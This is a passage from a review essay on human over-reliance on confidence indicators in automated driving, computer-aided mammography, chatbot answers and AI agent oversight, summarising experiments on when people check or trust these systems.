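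Another result is better evidence of unwarranted trust in the aid. Spain and Bliss told some participants that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores, and told others that it was obsolete. With poor images and a 50% reading, participants with the "expert" aid reported targets that were not there 68% of the time, against 58% for the others. The same reading meant the same chance of a target in both groups, so the flattering description made people more willing to say "target" without giving them good reason to.

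The experiment had an unaided comparison and many high confidence readings that turned out to be wrong. But the image disappeared before the reading appeared, so participants couldn't check one against the other. The experiment therefore shows how people weigh a number against a memory, whereas a driver can usually still look at the road.

### When drivers do catch silent failures

In a simulator at the University of Leeds, drivers noticed every silent failure. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) had thirty people take two automated motorway drives, each about twelve minutes long with six silent failures. At each failure, the car switched to manual control with the steering wheel 0.2 degrees off centre. On one drive, participants only had to watch the road and read out words from roadside signs. On the other, they also searched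 a touchscreen for arrows that pointed upwards.

The drivers eventually took control in all 360 cases, compared with 2 out of 120 in Iowa. The secondary arrows task still delayed their takeovers and made them leave their lane more often.

Most of the gap between the two experiments probably comes from their designs. The Leeds drivers knew that the automation would fail without warning, although the researchers had told them they did not need to look out for it. Failures came every few minutes, and the signs gave drivers a reason to look at the road. The simulator also moved, so they could feel a change in the car's motion while looking at the screen. "Eventually" is also a much easier standard than the Iowa deadline of five seconds from the furthest point of the drift.

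The Leeds dashboard was also accurate when the automation failed, as its icon changed to show that the system was no longer engaged. A driver who glanced at it would have learned of the failure, whereas an Iowa driver who glanced at the bar would have been falsely reassured. Louw and colleagues tracked drivers' eyes, which the Iowa study did not, and found that the arrows task changed how drivers divided their attention between the road and the dashboard. But their experiment included neither a false high reading nor a group without the icon.

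Drivers may also find some silent failures easier to see than others. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, compared silent and alerted failures in groups of cars following one another. They could model drivers' responses better from looming, the growth of the vehicle ahead in the driver's view, than from conventional reaction times. Looming is slow at first. If a car is closing on another at 10 metres per second, the car ahead looks about 11% larger after one second from a starting gap of 100 metres, but twice as large from a starting gap of 20 metres. A driver who glances up early may see nothing alarming, and a green bar gives the driver no reason to look again. If the car drifts onto an empty shoulder, the driver doesn't get this cue because there is no vehicle ahead.

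Past experience with a system also matters. In a 2019 simulator experiment on automatic emergency braking, participants had nine encounters with the system before a potentially fatal one in which it failed to detect a pedestrian. In the first nine, the system worked perfectly for one group, gave false alarms to another, and missed hazards that were not deadly for a third. People who had learned to expect misses avoided the pedestrian better than either of the other groups.

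For the people whose system had always worked, silence had been a reliable sign that nothing was wrong. Their reliance on it was understandable, but nine good encounters are a small sample when a pedestrian's life is at risk. False alarms offered no comparable protection, as we would expect from the distinction between compliance and reliance. All three groups had the braking system, so we can't tell whether people would have done better without it. The experiment suggests that reliance on silence depends on what drivers have experienced, and that it can change within a single session.

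In Iowa, drivers seem to have learned almost nothing from a first silent failure, since nearly all of them missed the second one too. A missed hazard straight ahead is probably easier to recognise as a failure than a jerk of the steering.

### Better information and less awareness

In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) had thirty participants ride through fog towards an intersection while playing a word game on a side screen. About seven seconds before the intersection, a message on that screen reported whether the car had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight on. Participants could follow the suggestion or overrule it. The information was correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Participants received a description of its reliability before each trial.

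People with the more reliable system trusted it more and were less aware of the situation around them. We would expect this from sensible reliance as well as from complacency. In the group with perfect information, lower awareness did no harm because there was never a mistake to catch. It would have done harm in the other groups, but those people also had good reason to stay alert.

Li and colleagues included no group that drove without the messages, so we can't tell whether people with information that was right 75% of the time were more or less alert than they would have been with only the view through the windscreen. The study also split only thirty people among three levels of reliability, about ten in each group. Other recent work, such as *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on interfaces that might help drivers deal with silent failures.

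### Trust after the indicator has been wrong

A driver who notices that the indicator was wrong should trust it less afterwards, but it is hard to tell from the Iowa study whether drivers do. Gaspar and colleagues report that the group with only the icon felt more comfortable and trusted the car more than the groups with a bar. They suggest that the lower trust was better calibrated because the car was imperfect. But the groups with a bar also saw four false drops in confidence that the icon group did not, and these could have lowered their trust even if nobody noticed a false high reading.

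Silence during a failure seems to damage trust when people notice the failure. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed data from fifty people who each took four drives of about five minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. At some point in each drive, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, cutting its safety margin from more than seven seconds to three and a half. Drivers got a message telling them to brake on two of the drives, and had to notice the tailgating without a message on the other two.

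Drivers' trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.66 after drives with the warning and 3.90 after drives without it, although the car drove equally badly in both. Drivers seem to have trusted the whole system more because it warned them of the problem, but their ratings also covered how well they understood the system and agreed with its decisions, and a warning would help with both. Heavy traffic lowered average trust from 4.96 to 4.35 after drives with a warning, but after drives without one the average was 3.89 regardless of traffic.

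Over the whole session, the share of people who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated car fell from 74% to 28%. Agreement that such a car is safer than manual driving fell from 58% to 24%. Everyone experienced failures both with and without warnings, so these drops can't be attributed to the silent failures alone. Participants' confidence in their own ability to take over changed much less. Correa-Jullian and colleagues did not test a confidence bar, so their results show how people react to a missing warning, not to a display that actively reassures them.

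We can work out how far trust in a bar ought to fall. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that the indicator's miss rate, *m*, is 0.1 or 0.4, and then goes through the eight Iowa failures, six with a warning and two without. If the driver notices all eight, the relative likelihoods of the two miss rates are:

*m* = 0.1: 0.1² × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.0053

*m* = 0.4: 0.4² × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.0075

The chance that the driver has the worse indicator is then 0.0075 ÷ (0.0053 + 0.0075), or about 58%. This is a modest change from 50% because the six correct warnings are evidence for the better indicator.

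A driver who misses both silent failures, or mistakes them for rough steering, will count only the six correct warnings. That driver's estimate of the chance of having the worse indicator falls to about 8%. Both drivers had the same bar and the same failures, but the less attentive one ends up trusting the bar much more. If that trust leads the driver to look up even less, they are more likely to miss the next false high reading too. This is only arithmetic, and nobody has shown that real drivers learn this way. But it suggests that asking people whether they trust an indicator is a poor way to find out whether it has failed.

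Timing matters for the same reason. If the first failure comes while the bar is green and the driver notices it, the chance that the indicator is the worse one should rise from 50% to 80%. If the first false high reading comes after six correct warnings, the chance should rise only from 8% to 26%. A long record of correct readings makes a driver slower to change their mind, and an owner will usually have seen a much longer record than a volunteer in a simulator.

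*How system failures and ransomwares affect drivers' trust and attitudes* describes an experiment with 37 drivers that compares silent failures with explicit ones, and failures early in a journey with late ones. The cases come from an analysis of how a car's displays might malfunction or be hacked, so the display itself can be the faulty part. A driver who sees a full green confidence bar while the car drifts has reason to doubt both the steering and the bar. A driver who blames only the steering may use the automation less but still believe the bar whenever the automation is on. Separate ratings of trust in the steering and the bar, taken before and after the first false high reading, would show which one the driver had stopped trusting.

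## Confidence marks on medical images and AI answers

It is easier to test whether an indicator replaces checking when the supervisor is reading an image or a written answer. Neither changes while someone looks at it, so an experimenter can leave a cancer unmarked, or put a high score on a wrong answer, and show other people the same item with no indicator. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays, using software boxes to highlight possible abnormalities. They set the boxes to catch 80% of the 120 X-rays with a nodule or mass, which left about 24 with one unmarked. A driver would need eight hours to encounter that many silent failures at the Iowa simulator's rate of two in forty minutes.

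Detection software of this kind marks areas that look suspicious, so an unmarked image is the equivalent of the full green bar. The software does not classify unmarked areas as healthy, but a reader may rely on the absence of marks as if it did.

### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

The best-known experiments on this used software that is now long out of date. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 mammogram readers in the UK 60 cases, half of them with cancer, along with the marks of a commercial detection program. Of the 30 cancer cases, the program had marked 10 correctly, put marks only in the wrong place in 11, and put no marks in 9. Nineteen other readers later saw the same cases without any marks. The table shows how often readers recalled patients with cancer for more tests.

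| Cancers | Readers with the program | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked | 21% | 46% |

Alberdi and colleagues consulted six experienced readers and concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% with the program and 54% without it.

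Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after seeing how badly the first had done, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The second group also did nine points better on the correctly marked cancers, where the program should have helped the first group. That difference could be due to chance. If it arose because the second group was more willing to recall patients, subtracting it cuts the gap for unmarked cancers from 21 points to 12.

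Readers who used the program may have searched unmarked images less carefully, which could be complacency. Or they may have seen something odd but decided it was harmless because the program hadn't marked it. Alberdi and colleagues think both happened, but recall decisions can't separate the two.

Eye tracking can show how marks on an image change where people look. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) had 47 people without medical training search noisy images for a target, some of them with an aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, the marks improved performance overall, but people looked at less of the image and missed unmarked targets more often than they missed comparable targets without the aid. In a second experiment, the aid gave information about the target's identity and did not improve performance. People again looked at less of the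 image but did not miss significantly more unmarked targets, so a narrower search doesn't always do harm.

Marks don't always save time either. In a British eye-tracking study of colon scans, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), the marks drew readers' eyes to growths sooner but made readers spend longer on the scans. Readers may have spent some of the extra time checking the marks.

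According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires readers to view an image without marks before they see it with them. This should keep the marks from influencing the first search. But a reader who knows that a second look is coming may do the first one less thoroughly. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "safety-net" effect. The pilots who waited for the altitude alerter before making their call behaved similarly. Alberdi's readers were also told to look at the films first, and that did not prevent the gap in the table.

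### How much an unmarked image should reassure

Alberdi's readers had some reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. All 20 had taken part in an earlier trial of the same program, with three sets of 60 cases. Each set contained only one or two unmarked cancers, and about one in seven unmarked images had a cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked images had one, or one in three. Nobody told the readers about the change, and the marks looked the same as before.

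Some of them did not notice that the program was now missing a much larger proportion of cancers. Only ten returned the questionnaire afterwards, but four of those thought the proportion was the same as in the trial. Five found the program's marks more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. They had learned in the trial how far to trust the absence of a mark, and they kept that trust when the program became much more likely to miss a cancer.

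*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that practising radiologists took a program's false alarm rate into account when it had flagged a cancer, but not when it hadn't. This is mostly reasonable, because the false alarm rate has little effect on an unflagged patient's chance of having cancer. Suppose that 1% of patients have cancer and the program misses 10% of cancers. If its false alarm rate rises from 5% to 30%, a flagged patient's chance of having cancer falls from 15% to 3%, while an unflagged patient's chance rises only from 0.11% to 0.14%. Ignoring the miss rate for unflagged patients would be a real mistake, since doubling it to 20% would roughly double their risk.

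### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately gave some participants misleading confidence scores. Participants decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They made a first guess, saw the AI's answer and percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

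In a second experiment, another 126 people also read a statement that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They practiced on ten photos and found out after each one whether they had been right. The gain in the table is the improvement from first guess to final answer, in percentage points.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, not told | Advice adopted, told | Gain, not told | Gain, told |
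|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

When the score was ten points too high, people lost about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. They lost slightly more when the score was too low, because they rejected good advice.

Without help, only 26% of people using the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and most thought its confidence scores were about right. They had little way of knowing better, since in the first experiment they practised on ten photos without learning the answers. Even with the answers, ten photos would have been too few to show whether the AI was overconfident, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

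After people were told about the AI's miscalibration, about three-quarters described it correctly. The rest gave a different answer, even though they had read the statement and ticked a box to confirm that they understood it. People followed the overconfident AI less when it was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before, just as a driver who learns that the confidence bar is too optimistic might stop trusting the steering. It would have made more sense to adjust only the confidence scores, for example by subtracting ten points from each score if the AI overstates its confidence by ten points.

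*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports a similar result for people without medical training who searched mammograms. The study varied how accurate the computer's marks were and whether people knew the marks' accuracy, and people made worse decisions when they knew it.

Li and colleagues showed that an overconfident score is worse than an accurate one. They had no group that saw the AI's answers without scores, so an overconfident score may still be better than none.

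### Hedges in words

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also express confidence through their wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase, so small differences mean little. According to the summary of this work in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people who saw uncertain wording were more likely to verify the information themselves.

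In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For two groups, half of the AI's answers contained a hedge. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the AI less often and get more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

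Kim and colleagues put hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were right, but they still improved accuracy. When an AI is wrong half the time and people are free to look things up, almost anything that makes them more sceptical will help. The same hedges on an AI that is right 95% of the time might do harm.

A model's wording can also fail to convey how confident it is internally. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probability a model internally assigned to its answer with the probability people gave that answer after reading the model's explanation. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one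 only 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases where the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence. People judged the model more accurately in those cases, but their own answers were no more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

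*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a more recent paper, reports less encouraging results. It tested rewording a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain. This was not a useful way to help people spot errors, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, which probably made right and wrong answers easier to separate than in ordinary use.

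### Whether people check confident answers less

Most of these experiments measured what people believed or which answer they gave. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded what people did to check a language model's answers. Their 192 participants each answered eight hard medical questions with the model's help, and the model was wrong on four. Links to sources and a Google search panel appeared next to each of the model's answers. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty display. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

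People who saw the step-by-step scores checked less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people with no display. They also clicked on links less, at 32% compared with 56%, but these figures may be clicks per question rather than the percentage of questions, because one interval in the paper's results runs above 100%.

The pattern of searches suggests that the step-by-step scores helped people choose which answers to check, even though the overall drop in searching looks like indicator complacency. When the model was wrong, people with the scores searched on 34% of questions, which matches the overall average for people with no display. When the model was right, they searched on only 16%, so nearly all of the drop came on answers that didn't need checking. People with no display searched at rates that did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.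 The display hardly made people complacent, since those who saw the step-by-step scores were about as accurate as those with no display (65% against 66%) and less confident in their own answers.

The shading on individual words is more worrying because it raised agreement with the model both when the model was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). People trusted the model more without getting better at judging when to trust it. This may be because most words had little shading, which made the whole answer look sound. The single score, the closest of the three to a confidence bar, did not significantly change agreement, searches or clicks.

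These results compare one display with another rather than high readings with low ones. But Villavicencio and colleagues balanced the questions for correctness and the size of the uncertainty, so about two of the wrong answers each person saw should have looked confident. Comparing searches on those answers with searches on the same answers in the group with no display would test indicator complacency directly.

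A much larger experiment measured only perceptions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong, such as a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence label 3.77 out of 5, and of answers with a low-confidence label 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The label, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right, therefore affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did, though both effects were small.

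Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who had very different ideas of what "confidence" meant. One used it to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is how a supervisor should use an indicator. Another thought a confident AI must already have verified its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that". Eight interviews can't show how common the second view is, but if it is common, a label can reduce checking even when its number is accurate, because people misunderstand what it measures.

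When participants in the experiment learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell by 1.4 points on average, and it fell further if the label had shown high confidence. Outside an experiment, a user who doesn't check a confident answer may never find out that it was wrong.

Checking also depends heavily on the setting and the person. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. On ChatGPT, where they did so most, the click rate was about 12%. A confidence label can't reduce checking much when people already check so little, just as the bar in the Iowa car couldn't much reduce attention to the road that was already low. Villavicencio's participants checked far more, probably because the search panel was right in front of them and the questions were medical.

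In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which gave people six questions each, 82 people consulted outside sources on all six and 63 did so on none. A confidence label might have no effect on people with such fixed habits and a large effect on the rest. If an experiment reported only the average effect, the label would seem to have a small effect on everyone.

### People who supervise AI agents

When an AI agent carries out a task with many steps, such as repairing a program or filling in forms on a website, its supervisor often sees only a short account of the work. Few agents come with a confidence bar, but supervisors use other signs in its place. The review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

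Passing tests are good evidence about what they cover, but tests written by an agent can repeat its mistakes. Suppose an agent calculating late fees from a list of dates reads 03/04 as 3 April when the customer meant 4 March. If the agent also writes the tests, it will probably make the same mistake there, and every test will pass. Rerunning them won't reveal the error, so the supervisor needs to check the agent's figure for a customer whose fee they already know. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls the general risk "substitution", because the system that took an action may also produce the validation and the confidence statement that justify it.

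In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing agents, 36 people ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A manager who counted their checks would have thought them diligent, as they would a driver who looks at the confidence bar every two seconds. Over-trust may not fully explain the result, since some people may not have known which check to make.

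Clearer displays do not necessarily fix over-trust. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Supervisors have a motive for taking shortcuts because checking takes time. *Waypoint* (2026), which reviews earlier research on programmers, cites a study in which programmers spent 22.4% of the session on verification, which would be nearly two hours of an eight-hour day. It also cites an experiment in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant produced more security flaws but rated their code as more secure.

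All of this concerns oversight in general, not stated confidence. A direct test would give two groups the same piece of an agent's work with a hidden defect, label it "high confidence" for only one group, and count how many people in each group reran the code or read it through.

### How far this carries over to driving

Someone who doubts an unmarked patch on a mammogram can go back and look again. A driver whose car is leaving its lane has only a few seconds, so a late check may be useless. But each check is much quicker for the driver, since looking up at the road takes about a second, while opening and reading a source can take several minutes. People who don't check sources might still check the road, although a driver has to do it hundreds of times on one trip and will nearly always find nothing wrong.

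Errors are also more common in image experiments than in ordinary use. Half of Alberdi's cases had cancer, whereas nearly all images in real screening are normal. The owner of a good car might see a false high reading once in several years. Alberdi's readers had more reason to keep searching than a radiologist at work or a driver, but they still missed more of the unmarked cancers than readers without the program did.

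Readers also see many cases, which should help them learn how often an indicator is wrong, but only if they find out which cases they got wrong. A radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer until the patient develops symptoms many months later, or may never hear about it. Li and colleagues left feedback out of their main task because people who work with an AI often don't learn the right answer straight away. By contrast, a driver who looks up and sees the car on the shoulder finds out at once, though most of the Iowa drivers did not look up in time.

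Chatbot users may be getting closer to the driver's situation. The models in the experiments by Kim, Steyvers and Villavicencio were wrong on roughly 35% to 50% of the questions, partly because the researchers chose hard ones, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Someone who uses a better model may not encounter a confident error for weeks. That person has better reason to skip checks than the participants did, but much less practice at noticing when a check is needed.

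## Designs that keep the task in view

No carmaker can rule out false high readings, so researchers have tried designs that keep drivers looking at the road while the reading is high, or that make a wrong reading easier to notice. Few of these researchers tested a car that was failing while the reading was high, so we often have to infer how a design would perform in that case from how it works.

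### Sending the driver's eyes to the road

*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs. The 215 participants sat in a simulated Level 3 car and watched one-minute documentaries on a head-up display, over the view of the road. One group had only the video. A second also had bars beside it that grew and changed from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third, a "check environment" message replaced the picture whenever uncertainty was high, although the sound continued. The fourth had both the bars and the message. The table shows the average number of seconds participants spent looking at the video during a drive of about 14 minutes.

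| Group | Whole drive | Excluding times of high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 | 430 |
| Bars | 512 | 465 |
| Pauses | 376 | 352 |
| Bars and pauses | 355 | 332 |

The pauses worked partly by removing the video, but most of the effect came while it was playing. Drivers who had only the pauses spent 97 fewer seconds on the video than drivers with no aid, and 78 of those seconds fell outside the times of high uncertainty. After a pause, they kept glancing at the road at intervals, which Gerber and colleagues call "echoes" of the interruption.

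The bars alone did not help. Drivers with bars looked at the video for 39 seconds longer than drivers with only the video, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Maps of their gaze suggest that they were also late to look at a pedestrian about to cross near the end of the drive, but the researchers only inspected the maps and did not test this statistically.

The right-hand column is close to a test of indicator complacency, because it compares attention with and without a bar while the bar is not red. But the car could not fail, because the "automated" drive was a recording of a person driving. The bars followed the average of 18 experts' ratings of how unstable or complex each moment seemed.

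Drivers did not seem to mind the pauses. Median usability scores were about 56 out of 100 in all four groups, and the groups remembered the documentaries about equally well. The safety benefit is less certain. Participants had to press a button when they saw certain roadside signs, and the groups did not differ reliably in how many they spotted. The video was also slightly transparent, so some people who seemed to be watching it may have been looking through it at the road.

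A pause depends on the same confidence estimate as a bar. If that estimate is wrongly high, the video keeps playing, and the driver's only protection is the habit of looking up formed during earlier pauses. Designers could add pauses that don't depend on the estimate. Gerber and colleagues ruled out a regular schedule because it would ignore uncertainty, but ignoring it would make the schedule useful when the estimate is wrong. If the video stopped for ten seconds in every minute, and a drift onto the shoulder took five seconds, a pause would overlap with a quarter of drifts, though sometimes only at the last moment of the drift.

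Another way to keep the driver's eyes on the road is to overlay the confidence reading on the view ahead. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, designed one overlay for steering and another for speed control. They asked 46 people to sort pictures by urgency. The pictures showed three levels of uncertainty through 11 visual features, such as size, colour and flashing. People sorted colours most consistently and liked them best. The researchers asked about "urgency" because people in a pilot study had struggled with the terms "uncertainty" and "reliability", which suggests that drivers might struggle with them too.

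Separate readings for steering and speed could help when a car is following its lane perfectly towards a stopped lorry. But the speed reading would have to account for what the sensors cannot detect, or both overlays would show high confidence. Nobody drove in the sorting experiment, so it doesn't show where drivers would look. He and colleagues tested capability bars that also lay on the road, and drivers with those bars paid less attention to surrounding traffic. An overlay can bring the driver's eyes close to a hazard without prompting the driver to look for one.

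After the heartbeat experiment, Kunze (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, moved away from displays that people have to look at directly. Kunze had found that a visual display reduced the benefits of showing uncertainty, and so developed a peripheral display, which a driver can notice while looking at something else. Lights at the edge of vision and vibrations in the seat can both work this way. This is useful when confidence falls, but when confidence stays falsely high, the display gives no warning and the driver keeps looking at the tablet.

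### Showing what the car has detected

A single confidence score leaves out whatever the car has failed to detect. Suppose a car has detected three vehicles ahead, with 97%, 98% and 99% confidence, and its indicator shows the lowest of these figures. If a pedestrian then steps into the road and the car does not detect them, the indicator still shows 97%. If the display instead draws a box around each detected object, the driver can see that the pedestrian has no box.

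This works only if the driver compares the display with the road. A driver who looks only at the boxes sees three marked vehicles and no sign of trouble. When the boxes appear on the windscreen over the real objects, the driver can compare them in one look, but with a dashboard screen the driver has to look at both places and match them up.

The missing box is useful even though a driver who notices it has already seen the pedestrian. The driver may be waiting for the car to brake, and the missing box is a sign that it won't.

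Wang and colleagues tested this idea with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Each driver went through six silent failures involving hazards such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or a parked car pulling out. Four equal groups of drivers saw either no added display, boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path as a green line on the road, or both the boxes and the line. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the green line ran into it. The researchers left out confidence numbers to avoid overloading drivers.

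Drivers with the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no added display, on a scale that went up to 7. Adding the planned path to the boxes removed most of that gain, perhaps because the view became too crowded. Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 cases analysed, but the display had no significant direct effect on their success. Wang and colleagues found only an indirect effect, in which the displays were associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness with more successful takeovers.

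The indirect effect is weaker evidence than it sounds, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware than someone who hasn't, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. With 12 drivers for each display, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate direct effect.

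The planned path had a more worrying effect, because it raised drivers' trust even though the car failed just as often for everyone. Compared with drivers who had no added display, those who saw the path alone trusted the car about 16 points more, and those who saw it with the boxes about 21 points more, on ratings that ran from 0 to 91. A smooth green line seems to reassure people much as a green bar might, although drivers can also use it to spot errors that boxes would not show, such as a plan to follow a strip of tar out of the lane.

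Boxes might also reduce attention to whatever has no box. They resemble the marks on mammograms, and Alberdi's readers recalled fewer patients with unmarked cancers when they had the marks than when they didn't. A pedestrian is much easier to see than a faint cancer, but a driver used to looking from box to box could still be late to notice a pedestrian without one. In three of Wang's six failures, the hazard was at first hidden from both the driver and the car, for example behind a parked vehicle, so the driver couldn't have noticed then that its box was missing.

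Wang's participants were also well prepared to make the comparison, since each had already practised with one silent failure. The researchers describe no secondary task, whereas the Iowa drivers were busy with trivia on a tablet, so the same boxes might not have helped them much.

### Signalling only doubt

If a green bar makes drivers complacent, designers could remove the green and show a signal only when the car's confidence is low. Drivers seem to like this idea. Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues gave 20 people a strip of lights above a tablet that ran from red to green as the car's stated reliability rose (*Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). In interviews afterwards, 70% said a car should show its reliability in risky situations. One participant wanted "not much" of this information, "otherwise I will not trust the car at all".

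The interviews also showed that most participants noticed only red, yellow and green, although the strip had many shades, and that they took green to mean all was good. Yet in training, a steady 80% reading, shown as yellowish green, had accompanied one failure in five overtaking encounters. A display without green would avoid this misreading.

Vibration suits such a display. In *Preliminary evaluation of variables for communicating uncertainties using a Haptic seat*, Kunze et al. (2018) found that stronger vibrations, and long pulses with short breaks, worked well for signalling that uncertainty had passed a threshold, but they could not recommend vibration for signalling that uncertainty had fallen.

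One objection is that drivers will take a lack of displayed doubt as reassurance, and logically they would be right to. With the better indicator in the earlier benchmark, a trip with no sign of doubt has a 1 in 9,500 chance of failure, whether the panel shows a full green bar or stays blank. Removing the green bar removes no information, so a perfectly rational driver would check the road equally often in both cases.

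In practice, people also rely on the absence of a warning. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm and the marks on mammograms both signalled only doubt, yet people still seem to have taken a missing alarm or mark as reassurance.

A blank panel is also harder to check than a lit one. A green bar goes dark when it loses power, so an observant driver can see that something is wrong, but a doubt-only display without power looks the same as it does in normal operation. The take-off warning at Detroit had this weakness.

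The main remaining argument for the proposal is that drivers would not have to keep checking a gauge for changes. Kunze's participants disliked having to do this with the heartbeat, and one of Faltaous's said that it was easier to look straight at the road. An experiment to test whether a blank panel also reassures people less than a green one would have to give two groups the same car, warnings and missed failures, and show green to only one group.

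### Asking the driver to watch

After a takeover request, the driver has only a few seconds to look up, understand the situation and act. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested an earlier alert called a monitoring request, after which the driver should watch the road but need not take control. Participants played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself through towns. Twelve seconds before each zebra crossing, a gong and the words "Please monitor" sounded, and a yellow eye appeared on the dashboard. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, leaving five seconds to avoid them. The same participants also took a drive with takeover requests only.

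Lu and colleagues analysed data from 38 drivers. With monitoring requests, the drivers braked 0.44 seconds sooner after the takeover request, and on average they already had a hand on the wheel when it came. An extra 0.44 seconds of hard braking can cut a car's speed by 13 km/h. Someone braked unnecessarily only once in 114 crossings without pedestrians.

On a final drive, pedestrians stepped out after a monitoring request, and no takeover request came. The researchers had told participants that the car would issue a takeover request if it detected a critical event, but had not warned them that it would fail to detect one. Three of the 38 drove into the pedestrians. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and they said afterwards that they had expected a takeover request. The others braked in time but later than before, on average 2.37 seconds after the first pedestrian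 became visible, compared with 1.82 seconds at the second takeover request on the drive with both alerts.

These three crashes show that having the task in view is not always enough. The drivers could see the pedestrians but had learned to brake when the alarm sounded. Lu describes an earlier experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers were more likely to intervene when needed if they kept their hands on the wheel while monitoring, but the three drivers who crashed were already doing that.

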